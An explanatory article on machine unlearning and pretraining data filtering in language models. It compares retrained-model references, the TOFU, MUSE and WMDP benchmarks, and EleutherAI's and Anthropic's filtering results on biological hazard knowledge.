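# Is a model retrained without the data the right standard for removing knowledge from a language model?

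## What does it mean to judge unlearning against a model retrained without the data?

Machine unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget something it learned, such as a private medical record, a copyrighted novel or a body of hazardous knowledge, while keeping everything else. Researchers usually judge the result by comparing it with a second model trained from scratch on the same data minus the unwanted part.

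A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which a program runs the model over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly scraped from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting each next token. Fine-tuning is a later and far shorter round of training on a small, chosen collection of texts, which adapts the pretrained model to some task. In both stages, each text slightly changes a very large number of parameters, and the next text changes the same ones again, so documents are not stored as separate entries. Nobody can find a single document in the parameters and delete it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, contrast this with a database, where an administrator can find an entry and delete it.

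A developer can, however, edit the corpus. The documents whose influence has to be removed are the *forget set*, and the rest are the *retain set*. Training a new model from scratch on the retain set, with the same recipe, produces the *retrained model*. The forget set cannot have influenced this model because it was not used in training. Researchers often call this retraining the "gold standard" of unlearning, but Bogen and colleagues keep the phrase in quotation marks because they doubt that this standard suits every purpose.

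### Exact and approximate unlearning

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give a compact version of the formal definitions, which grew out of earlier work on data deletion. Let D be the full training set, F the forget set, and D − F the retain set. Write Train for the training procedure. Training involves chance, since the order in which documents arrive varies between runs and changes the outcome. Train(D − F) therefore stands for a whole distribution of models that the recipe could produce. An unlearning procedure takes a model trained on D, together with F, and returns an altered model. It achieves *exact unlearning* if, for every D and every F within it,

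> Unlearn(Train(D), F) has the same distribution as Train(D − F).

If unlearning produces the same distribution of models as retraining without the data, no test can do better than chance at telling which process produced a given model. Some training schemes meet this requirement with less computation than full retraining, but the developer has to adopt them before the original training begins, and they scale badly to large language models.

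*Approximate unlearning* relaxes the equality by requiring only that the distance between the two distributions stay within some tolerance. The distance can be between the models' parameters or between their behaviour, meaning their outputs for some set of prompts. Yoon and colleagues accept many choices of distance but always compare against the retrained model.

One widely used choice comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much the output of a computation can reveal about any single person's data. Let X be the unlearned model and Y the retrained one, both of them random for the reason just given. The procedure is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every set S of possible outcomes,

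> Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ
>
> Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[X ∈ S] + δ

Here Pr is probability, and S can be any event, such as the model completing a certain sentence with a certain name. The number ε (epsilon) limits the factor by which the two probabilities may differ, and e is the constant equal to about 2.718. The number δ (delta) is a small extra allowance on top of that factor. When ε and δ are both zero, the definition is the same as exact unlearning. Suppose that ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and the retrained model produces the name with probability 20%. The unlearned model must then produce it with a probability between about 17% and 23%, so a model that produces the name too rarely also fails.

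Neither definition refers to what the model knows. If the retain set also contains the answer to a question about the forget set, the retrained model may well answer it, and a correctly unlearned model should too. Unlearning must also remove any useful skill that came only from the forget set.

Checking the inequalities directly would require training many models. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies. Nobody can do that with large language models, so in practice researchers retrain one model, or a handful, and compare a few statistics.

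### Why the standard fits one person's record

The standard came from a legal right to deletion and the cost of retraining. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Machine learning researchers commonly take this right to cover models trained on the data too, though that reading is disputed. Deleting the entire model over one request would be excessive, since it was also trained on thousands of other people's data. Retraining without the person's data would satisfy the request precisely, but Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, cite a cost of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and requests keep arriving. With a 30-day deadline, a developer couldn't use the same retraining run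 for Alice's request and one that Bob makes 31 days later.

Unlearning research began as a search for a cheaper way to get the same result as retraining without the data. The retrained model is a reasonable standard for that purpose, because it is what the developer would have delivered if cost were not a concern.

Retraining without the data is a good standard for its original case, as the example of a single patient's record shows. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the hypothetical example of such a record in the training data of a diagnostic model. The forget set is easy to specify because it is just that record. Most of its details probably appear in no other document, so a model retrained without the record will lack them. Even if the model never recites the record, an outsider who can establish that it was in the training set can link the patient to the disease. The technique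 for establishing this, *membership inference*, typically looks at how well the model predicts the text, because unusually good prediction suggests that the text was in the training data. Crude unlearning can also expose the patient by making the prediction abnormally bad. The patient is protected if the model treats the record like any other record from outside its training data, as the retrained model does.

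Some risk remains. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who types in a few public facts about the patient and gets back a correct guess at the patient's health, which the model bases on the records of similar people. For an erasure request this may be tolerable, provided that those other people consented to the use of their data. (California's privacy regulators are stricter, and treat some inferences about a person as that person's data.)

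### Two aims under one word

Success means something different when the developer wants to remove a subject. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing given training data from suppressing unwanted content in a model's output, and they attribute much confusion to the use of "unlearning" for both. Whether suppression counts as unlearning is still disputed. For choosing a standard, the useful distinction is between removing the influence of given documents and removing knowledge of a subject. The first succeeds if the model is as it would have been without those documents, while the second succeeds if the model can no longer answer questions about the subject, whichever documents it learned the answers from.

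Either aim can succeed while the other fails. A developer can train a model to reply "I don't know" to every question about a book without undoing the book's influence on its parameters. Conversely, Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, so it is something like a retrained model with respect to those images. It still draws a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the data included people's own photographs, some of them perhaps taken at Disney World.

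Success at the second aim is usually measured with a test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, written by specialists at a cost of more than $200,000. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are a proxy because they cover knowledge that is closely related to hazardous knowledge or leads up to it, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material before publication. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, matters most here.

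Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will get 25% right on average, which is called the *chance level*. On a test of a thousand questions, guessing gives a score between about 22% and 28% nineteen times out of twenty. An unlearning method does well if it brings the score down towards 25% without changing scores on tests of general ability. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, since reliably avoiding the right answer takes some ability to recognise it. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts it knows.

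This procedure does not use a retrained model. Li and colleagues present their work as a departure from earlier methods, most of which erased particular samples or facts. They define the target by its content, not by a list of training documents. A developer could still ask how a model retrained without the subject would score on WMDP-Bio, but that score would not necessarily be 25%.

### How benchmarks build a reference

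Most of researchers' experience with retrained models comes from benchmarks of the first kind. The best known is *TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the field's "de facto testbed". Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with details such as birthplaces, prizes and parents' professions, and write 20 questions and answers about each. They then fine-tuned a small pretrained model on all 200 authors. The forget set consists of 2, 10 or 20 of these authors, and the reference is the same pretrained model fine-tuned only on the rest. Because the authors are invented, no web page in the pretraining corpus describes them, so leaving their documents out of fine-tuning also leaves out the facts about them.

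To compare the unlearned model with the reference, Maini and colleagues compute a *truth ratio* for every question about a forgotten author, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard statistical test, then measures the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the two models' ratios and converts it into a p-value, which the team calls *forget quality*. A high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the models. With 1% of the authors to forget, none of the four methods the team tried reached even 0.05. Some methods scored well on larger forget sets, but only by severely damaging the model.

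Lu and colleagues, who use TOFU to test their own method, quote a question about an invented author whose father is a radiologist, asking which of his books most reflects his father's profession. The reference model, which had no training data on this author, made up a plausible title, "The X-Ray of Shadows". On a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, where 1 is a perfect match, the reference model averaged 0.38 on the forgotten authors, against 0.91 for the model before unlearning. A model trained to say "I don't know" scored 0.03. Judged against the retrained model, that score is a failure, because a model without the facts guesses fluently instead of refusing. For someone who only wants the facts kept private, refusal might be the better outcome.

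Matching the retrained model on one statistic is also weaker than meeting the formal definition. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) applied a common unlearning method to 1% of the fictional authors in TOFU. Forget quality rose from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵, which still fails the test but looks like a large improvement. Yet the unlearned model gave the original answers word for word. When Cho and colleagues computed forget quality with those answers instead of paraphrases, it was 10⁻³¹. The measurement is at fault here, and they keep the retrained model as their ideal.

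The other benchmark with a retrained reference, *MUSE*, uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels instead of invented people. It starts from base models that were not trained on this material, then fine-tunes one copy on the forget and retain sets together and a second copy, the reference, on the retain set alone. The reference does not score zero here either. On questions about the novels, it scores 28.9 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 59.4 for the copy trained on the novels. Some of that overlap is wording that any fluent reply would share with the correct answer, and some probably comes from the retain set, which for the novels consists of fan-written encyclopedia articles about the same series.

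*MUSE* applies two standards. For privacy, it compares the success of membership inference on the unlearned model with its success on the retrained model, and counts a difference in either direction as a fault. For knowledge of the text, it counts lower scores as better, even when they fall below the retrained model's. Two of the eight methods it tested got the best possible score on the news questions, 0, but also scored 0 on the material that the model should have kept.

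### What these references leave out

In both benchmarks, "retraining" means repeating the fine-tuning and leaving the pretrained base alone, as it does in many papers. Lu and colleagues open with the $100 million cost of GPT-4, but their own "Retraining" baseline fine-tunes an existing model on the retain set, which took about 20 minutes on one processor for the TOFU data. They consider repeating a full pretraining run too expensive for benchmarking. Their setting is realistic in some cases, such as a healthcare firm that adapts a public model to its own patient data and later has to delete some of it. Maini and colleagues also acknowledge that TOFU covers only what a model learned in fine-tuning. They chose this scope because it gives them full control over the model's exposure to the facts.

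Real subjects don't offer that control. A model learns biology in pretraining, so repeating only the fine-tuning would leave nearly all of that knowledge in place. The knowledge is also spread over textbooks, journal articles, news reports, encyclopedias and forum posts, many of which are mainly about something else, and somebody has to decide which of them belong in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Spider-Man. Removing the copyrighted pictures leaves pictures of people in Halloween costumes, while removing everything that might help a model draw him would take out comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. Facts about biology also follow, at least in part, from other facts about biology, whereas nothing left on the web would let a model work out the profession of an invented author's father.

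For knowledge about an invented author, the retrained model is the same as a *never-exposed model*, an ideal model whose training data did not contain the knowledge in any document, fragment or paraphrase. The two models can differ when the knowledge to be removed is a whole subject, and the benchmarks cannot be used to measure by how much. Finding out requires pretraining a model from scratch on a corpus from which a keyword list or a classifier has removed the subject. This *filtered model* is the closest possible approximation to a retrained model for a subject, and its score on a test such as WMDP-Bio need not be 25%, the score expected from random guessing.

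## How much does a model still know about a subject left out of its training?

Researchers measure this by giving the same test to a model trained on filtered data and to a baseline pretrained on the whole corpus. If the two models share their design, size and training settings, any difference in score too large to be noise comes from the missing documents. Few academic groups can afford this, and the companies that can rarely publish the comparison. In August 2025 two teams published it for hazardous knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* covers biology. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports work at the AI company Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

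In both experiments the filtered model scored lower than the unfiltered baseline, with little or no loss of general ability. How much knowledge appeared to remain depended on the test. The filtered models kept between half and two thirds of the baseline's advantage over guessing on multiple-choice questions, but almost none of it on a cloze test, which hides the options from the model.

### How the two teams built their models

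EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford on models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion tokens came from a public collection of about 410 million English web documents. The last 50 billion were for annealing, a final phase of pretraining that uses a smaller amount of better material. Half of these were more web text, and most of the rest were scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions. The team chose a mixture rich in science because an unfiltered baseline that did badly on WMDP-Bio would have left no knowledge for the filter to remove. One training run took about five days on 128 processors, and the computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000.

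The filter starts from a keyword list. Along with its questions, WMDP includes about 24,000 biology papers close to the hazardous topics and about 66,000 papers on general biology. EleutherAI had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers in the first group and then check that each term, taken alone, pointed to biological risk. EleutherAI then dropped terms that appeared too often in the general papers, which left 6,178. Any document containing two or more of these terms fails the keyword test.

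The list caught 98% of the labelled documents on the subject, but it also flagged a lot of harmless text. Depending on the labelled set, only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were on the subject. The team therefore built a second version, in which a classifier (a small language model fine-tuned to distinguish the two kinds of document) scores everything the list flags and returns the documents it clears to the corpus. In the annealing phase, the list alone removed 9.36% of documents and the list and classifier together removed 4.96%, so the classifier cleared nearly half of what the list had flagged. In the main phase, the list alone removed 8.42%, or about 35 million documents. EleutherAI calls the list alone the "strong filter" in both phases. Even the most elaborate combination added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

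A model trained only on data that passed the strong filter counts as a retrained model under the formal definitions, but its forget set includes a large amount of harmless biology and medicine. Any developer who filters out a subject has to choose between deleting too much and leaving some of the subject in.

Chen and colleagues also pretrained pairs of models from scratch. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of documents. This departs slightly from the strict definition of a retrained model, which trains on less data than the original, but it means the amount of training cannot explain a difference between the two.

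The team used a classifier to score every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. No labelled collection of harmful documents existed, so they had a language model write examples by answering harmful questions from WMDP and harmless ones from a science exam. The team then compared six methods on these synthetic documents by F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. A large model with written instructions scored highest, at 0.96, but running it over an entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so the team used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

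Scores on labelled examples were a poor guide to a filter's effect. When Chen and colleagues added the instructed classifier as a second step after the fine-tuned one, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the baseline. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. So a developer has to pretrain a model and test it to find out how a filter affects its knowledge.

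### The scores

EleutherAI reports results mainly on two versions of WMDP-Bio. The first is an ordinary multiple-choice test on a "robust" subset of 868 questions, which excludes the questions that models could most easily guess. The second is a cloze test on 1,076 questions, in which the model is never shown the four options together. The researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, correct for its length, and count the most probable answer as the model's choice.

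The table gives scores in per cent for the baseline and the four possible combinations of filters. MMLU is an exam on 57 subjects, from law to physics.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered baseline) | None | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
| Keyword list | Keyword list | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 |
| Keyword list | List and classifier | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 |
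| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.25 | 25.74 | 43.91 |
| List and classifier | Keyword list | 36.75 | 25.19 | 43.16 |

Filtering lowered the models' scores by about 6 to 9 points on the multiple-choice test, 10 to 12 points on the cloze test, and less than two points on MMLU. Three of the four filtered models had a slightly higher average than the baseline across four general tests.

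There is a clear gap between the baseline and the filtered models as a group, but the four filters are hard to rank. With 868 questions, chance can move a score by about three points in either direction, and the filtered models are within three points of one another. The strong filter has the lowest cloze score of the four but the second-highest multiple-choice score.

In an experiment by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with a margin of 0.4 points on each figure. Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant drop, and results in mathematics were noisy. They tried several thresholds, and these results come from the one they chose as a good balance between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping useful science. Their method may therefore be able to remove more.

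### From scores to the share kept

A fall of 2.9 points looks small, and Chen and colleagues describe the same fall as a 33% reduction. Both descriptions are accurate. Only the part of a score above the 25% chance level can reflect knowledge. The share of that part which survives filtering is

> share kept above chance = (filtered score − 25) / (unfiltered score − 25)

Anthropic's unfiltered model scored 33.7%, which is 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing. Its filtered model scored 30.8%, which is 5.8 points above. The filtered model kept two thirds of the advantage over guessing (5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67) and lost one third, which is the 33% in the announcement.

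There is a simple reason to count this way. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses blindly on all the others. Then

> score = k + (1 − k) / 4

and the score minus 25% equals three quarters of k. Under that assumption the points above chance are proportional to the number of questions the model can answer, and the share kept is the filtered model's k divided by the baseline's k. For EleutherAI's multiple-choice test, the baseline would know the answers to 24% of the questions and the filtered models to between 12% and 16%. The assumption is crude, because a model may also know enough to rule out one or two options without knowing the answer.

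On that test the baseline scores 42.97%, which is 17.97 points above the 25% expected by chance. The filtered models score between 33.99% and 36.75%, or 8.99 to 11.75 points above chance, so they keep 50% to 65% of the baseline's advantage. On the cloze test the baseline scores 11.34 points above chance. The filtered model with the highest cloze score, 26.77%, keeps 16% of that advantage. The one with the lowest, 24.44%, is just below chance, so it keeps nothing that the test can detect.

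| Experiment and test | Unfiltered baseline | Filtered models | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, WMDP | 33.7 | 30.8 | 67% |
| EleutherAI, all of WMDP-Bio | 52.79 | 39.91 to 41.16 | 54% to 58% |
| EleutherAI, robust multiple choice | 42.97 | 33.99 to 36.75 | 50% to 65% |
| EleutherAI, cloze | 36.34 | 24.44 to 26.77 | none to 16% |

The percentages are imprecise because dividing by a small number magnifies errors. Anthropic's baseline scored only 8.7 points above chance, so within the margins of error on its two scores, the share kept could be anywhere from 59% to 75%. The cloze result is also uncertain. All four filtered models scored within the range that guessing would usually produce on 1,076 questions, about 22.4% to 27.6%. But given sampling error, the model that scored 26.77% could have a true score near 29%, which would mean it kept more than a third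 of the baseline's advantage.

EleutherAI's summary of its results as a fall to "near-random chance" fits the cloze scores well, but the multiple-choice scores remain 9 to 12 points above the 25% expected from guessing.

### Hints in the options

One explanation for the disagreement is that a multiple-choice question contains clues that a cloze question lacks. EleutherAI found that always picking the longest of the four answers on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, probably because question writers add qualifications to the correct answer to make it strictly true. The two filtered models that EleutherAI tested on the full set of questions scored lower, at 39.91% and 41.16%. A model could therefore score 40% on the full test without knowing anything about the subject.

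To find the questions with such hints, the team showed three larger language models the four options without the question. The models scored 54.67%, 51.38% and 50.12%, compared with 25% for random guessing. One model's training data was collected before WMDP came out, so it could not have memorised the answers. All three picked the right option on the same 405 questions, 32% of the test. EleutherAI removed these, leaving 868 questions as the robust subset.

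The hints inflated all three models' scores. The unfiltered baseline got 73% on the 405 removed questions and 43% on the robust subset. One filtered model got 49% and 35%, and the other got 57% and 34%.

Some of the removed questions did test biology, however. A model given four statements without a question can sometimes pick the right one because it is the only true one, which requires some knowledge of biology. This may partly explain why filtering lowered scores on these questions too, by 17 to 24 points.

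Removing them also leaves the guessing floor uncertain. A model that chooses at random still averages 25% on any fixed set of four-option questions. But a model without knowledge of the subject may instead follow whatever hints remain, and its score then depends on how often those hints point to the right answer.

They may lead to scores above 25%. The published figures allow a rough check. One model's score of 54.67% on all 1,273 questions means 696 right answers. It got all 405 of the removed questions right, which leaves 291 correct answers out of 868, or 34%. The same arithmetic gives 29% and 27% for the other two models. So three models that never saw the questions would still score between 27% and 34% on the "robust" subset, and the filtered models score at about the top of that range. The three models are much larger than EleutherAI's and were trained on ordinary unfiltered data, so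 their knowledge of biology may have helped them.

Selection can also lower the floor below 25%. Removing the questions on which hints work leaves a larger proportion on which they mislead. If the longest answer were right on all 405 removed questions, the longest-answer rule would score only about 21% on the rest.

The share kept depends heavily on the floor. With a floor of 30% instead of 25%, the filtered models keep between 31% and 52% of the baseline's advantage on the multiple-choice test. With a floor of 22%, they keep between 57% and 70%. The range of "half to two thirds" assumes a floor of exactly 25%, but nobody has measured the floor for these models. Measuring it would take little work. The team could show the filtered models the options without the questions, as it did with the three larger models, and use the resulting score as the floor.

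### Recognising an answer and producing one

Hints are probably not the only cause of the gap. A model that sees four options can also compare them, and general biology is often enough to rule one out. Someone who has never studied a particular virus can still reject the claim that it feeds and divides like a bacterium. A model that ruled out one wrong option on every question and guessed among the other three would score about 33%, close to the filtered models' results. Filters deliberately leave general biology in the corpus, so a filtered model should be able to do some of this. Whether that counts as leftover knowledge of the hazardous subject is partly a matter of definition.

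The cloze test removes this help, but it also misses some real knowledge. For example, the correct answer to a question about which organ pumps blood might be worded as "a muscular organ in the chest". A model that knows the answer is the heart may still assign this wording a lower probability than a wrong answer with more natural phrasing, and the test then counts the model as not knowing the answer.

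In EleutherAI's comparison with other public models, Google's Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) scored 52% on the robust multiple-choice subset, nine points above the unfiltered baseline, but both scored 36% on the cloze test. Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) scored 65% on multiple choice and 46% on cloze. By the known-or-guessed formula, it would know 53% of the answers on the first test and 28% on the second. A cloze score at chance is therefore weaker evidence of ignorance than it appears, because a model can show knowledge clearly in one format and barely at all in the other.

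Unfamiliarity with exams does not explain the filtered models' low multiple-choice scores. Filtering might have removed exam-style texts from the corpus and made the models worse at taking tests, so the team fine-tuned the baseline and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after applying the keyword list to them. Both gained about two points, the baseline rising from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered model from 33.87% to 35.83%. (The starting scores differ by a few tenths of a point from those in the first table.) The gap between the two models stayed at just under ten points.

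In a third test, EleutherAI had Anthropic's model Claude write 1,000 new multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers in the WMDP collection, with instructions not to make the correct answer the longest one. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance, although this time they could see all four options. They did far better when the prompt included the abstract. So the multiple-choice format alone does not raise filtered models' scores well above 25%.

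That fits the view that much of the remaining advantage on WMDP-Bio comes from hints in its answer options, but it fits another explanation equally well. The new questions are about details of single papers, and the keyword list came from the same collection of papers, so the filter was especially likely to have removed any text containing the answers. WMDP-Bio has a wider range of questions, including some that general biology can help to answer.

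In this experiment, the filter removed roughly 30% to 70% of the baseline's above-chance accuracy on multiple-choice questions, assuming that guessing alone scores between 22% and 30%, and nearly all of it on the cloze test. What remained is some mixture of general biology, hints, and facts from documents the filter missed. If the filtered model is used as the reference for judging unlearning, the target depends on the test, at about 35% on one and about 25% on the other.

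### Limits of the evidence

Both experiments used models that knew little about the subject even without filtering. EleutherAI stopped training at 550 billion tokens to limit cost, once its baseline had passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. Llama 3.1, at a similar size, scores 72%. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic describe their models only as medium-sized, and their baseline of 33.7% leaves little knowledge for a filter to remove. The two baselines are also hard to compare because Anthropic filtered for a wider set of topics, did not report removing guessable WMDP questions, and has not made its corpus public.

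A stronger baseline would make the measurement more precise, because its score could fall further before reaching chance. It could also change the answer. A more capable model might learn more from the few relevant documents that slip through a filter, and might work out more from general biology, but it also has more detailed knowledge to lose. Neither experiment varied model size, so they can't show which effect is larger.

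The evidence also comes almost entirely from one family of questions. WMDP tests facts, while a real project would also need planning, laboratory skill and the ability to recover from mistakes. It has no questions on radiological or nuclear topics, so Anthropic's CBRN filter went untested on two of its four categories. EleutherAI's models process only text and were not trained further to become assistants, so they don't show how a chatbot built on filtered data would answer in free conversation.

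The filter's keyword list also draws on the papers that specialists used to write WMDP-Bio questions, so it is likely to work best on the topics the test covers. A developer without such a close guide to the test would probably leave more of the subject in the corpus. This bias makes the filtered models seem to know less than they would on a fresh test of the same subject. The hints in the answer options make them seem to know more, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

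### Filtering experiments since then

Researchers have pretrained more filtered models in 2026, mostly using harmless subjects as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, and the models scored around chance on two medical exams. They chose medicine because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous capabilities. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also worked with medical knowledge, in models of about one billion parameters.

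The closest thing to a new result on a hazardous subject comes from models trained on protein sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which the UK AI Security Institute published in October, compares models trained with and without the proteins of viruses. Filtering made the models meaningfully worse at predicting properties of viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins largely intact. The researchers call it "moderately effective". Because these models have no books or web pages from which to pick up incidental facts about viruses, the result is only weak evidence of how much a model trained on English text would still know.

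Companies that train large models have published much less. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of the open model it released in August 2025, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to the model's documentation, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). EleutherAI objected at the time that no developer had described how it filtered its data, how much it removed or how this affected the model's abilities. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind the EleutherAI experiment, told Fortune that companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright concerns.

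The documentation has not improved much since. The developer of Beam, a language model released in November 2026, removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data from its corpus and, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), postponed filters for individual harms to future versions. In August 2026 the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still relied on the two experiments from 2025 as its evidence that filtering reduces knowledge related to biological risk. It adds that precise comparisons are difficult because developers often omit basic information such as how much data they filtered. Of the companies with the means to train a matched pair of large models, only Anthropic appears to have published such a pair's scores on hazardous subjects, and its unfiltered model answered about one question in three correctly.

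## Why does some knowledge survive, and does it shrink with better filters and larger models?

A model trained on filtered data can still learn about the removed subject from documents the filter missed, from stray passages in documents about something else, from texts the filter lets through on purpose, and by inference from individually harmless facts. A more accurate filter removes much of the first two sources but can't remove the other two.

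CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, can still draw Mickey Mouse. Its developers in effect filtered by licence, and the example shows how knowledge might survive such a filter. A scanned Disney cartoon posted with a false open licence would be a missed document. A street scene with a child in a Mickey T-shirt would be a stray fragment. A tourist's snapshot from Disney World, which the photographer had the right to share, would be a permitted text. Even a model that had never seen the character might arrive at something close to him from other cartoon mice and a caption mentioning round ears and red shorts.

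Bogen and colleagues attribute CommonCanvas's ability to draw the mouse to photographs in its training data. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it by removing those photographs and retraining the model. Whatever the cause, an unlearning method that matched CommonCanvas perfectly would also leave a model that can draw the mouse.

Bogen and colleagues describe a tempting but incorrect legal argument that has the same problem. A company accused of copying an artist's work could retrain its model without that work, show that the new model produces the same image, and conclude that the work was not the cause. They reject this reasoning because copies and derivatives of the work may remain in the data. Similarly, a filtered model that still answers a question about the removed subject isn't necessarily using general knowledge.

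### Documents the filter missed

Developers who filter hazardous subjects don't publish lists of what slipped through. Models with a historical cutoff are a harmless comparison. Their developers train them only on text from before a certain year, so the removed subject is everything that happened later, and leaks are easy to spot.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, pretrained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion tokens of English text dated 1700 to 1913, nearly all from digitised books in Harvard's library. They removed web addresses, publishers' notes, and the stamps and catalogue numbers that libraries had added. They asked the model about 1,744 historical events and had another model grade the answers by two criteria. The strict criterion required the correct year and some correct information not already in the question, while the relaxed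 one did not require the year.

The best-performing version of the model got 6.2% of the events before the cutoff right on the strict criterion and 20.3% on the relaxed one. For the 1,168 later events, it got 0.1% and 0.6% right, or about one and seven events respectively. Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to particular volumes. The leaks came from a field in the library's records that holds the year of printing for a single book but can hold the year the journal began for a journal. As a result, a volume from the 1960s was treated as a text from before 1913.

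These low leakage rates depend on the model's ability as well as on the filter. A model that recalls only one in sixteen of the events it was supposed to learn about will seldom recall one that entered its training data by accident. The weakest of the historical models, with 1.2 billion parameters, leaked nothing, but it also failed every question about its own period on the strict criterion. Luo and colleagues found leakage mainly in the two largest models and expect it to increase with scale. That is a reasonable guess, but too few events leaked to measure a trend.

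The other large model was talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes it as trained only on text from before 1931. According to Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026), when talkie was asked who was president in 1936 and which laws he had signed, it named Roosevelt and three New Deal acts with their dates. Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so talkie could have guessed his name, but the names and dates of the acts must have come from later text that should not have been in its training data.

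### Fragments inside documents about something else

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned some French from an English corpus. Rathi and Radford recall that its English training documents occasionally included a phrase such as "Je ne suis pas un imbecile", and that the model could produce basic French when the prompt called for it. A classifier that judged whole documents would have correctly labeled these pages as English. Removing them all would have discarded a great deal of English text to get rid of very little French.

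Medicine is spread through ordinary web pages in the same way. Rathi and Radford classified every token of an educational web corpus as medical or not. They found at least one medical token in 77% of the documents, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier flagged only 18% of the documents as medical, so at least 19% pass the document filter even though more than a tenth of their text is medical. The flagged documents are also only about half medical, so the filter removes roughly one harmless token for every medical one. Some of the scattered medical tokens are surely false alarms, since even a classifier with a small error rate will flag something in a long page, but these are unlikely to account for documents that are more than a tenth medical.

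Fragments can also get in through documents that belong in the training set. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model with a knowledge cutoff, mentions another developer's small model trained on Chinese texts from before 1424. The developer later discovered that 19% of the documents contained eighteenth-century edits. A filter based on the date of each work would not have caught these edits.

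### The same facts in permitted texts

Some knowledge survives filtering because the documents a filter keeps can contain facts it is meant to remove. Rathi and Radford counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and the study of viruses as medicine, but not public health, epidemiology, psychiatry, pregnancy and childcare, or biochemistry without a medical use. But a guide to pregnancy explains anaemia and infections, and a report on an epidemic explains how a disease spreads. They based the boundary mainly on the topics of the exams they planned to use as tests. This is sensible for an experiment, but a test with different topics would probably show that more medical knowledge remained.

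Bogen and colleagues call such boundaries "difficult, if not arbitrary". A more accurate classifier does not help, because these texts are on the permitted side by definition. The developer can only remove them by moving the boundary outwards, which also removes more of the neighbouring subjects. EleutherAI left general biology in its filtered corpus to avoid this loss.

Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for tokens that contain medical knowledge, but they want to remove tokens that make the model better at medicine. The two sets overlap a great deal but aren't identical. Some texts may improve a model's medical answers without mentioning medicine, and a keyword list can't identify them.

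### Facts that no document states

Even a perfect filter would leave text from which a model might work out what is missing. This happens all the time in a trivial form. Bogen and colleagues point out that deleting every mention of a phone number does not stop a model from generating it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like. Deducing a particular missing fact is harder, and *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models can do it.

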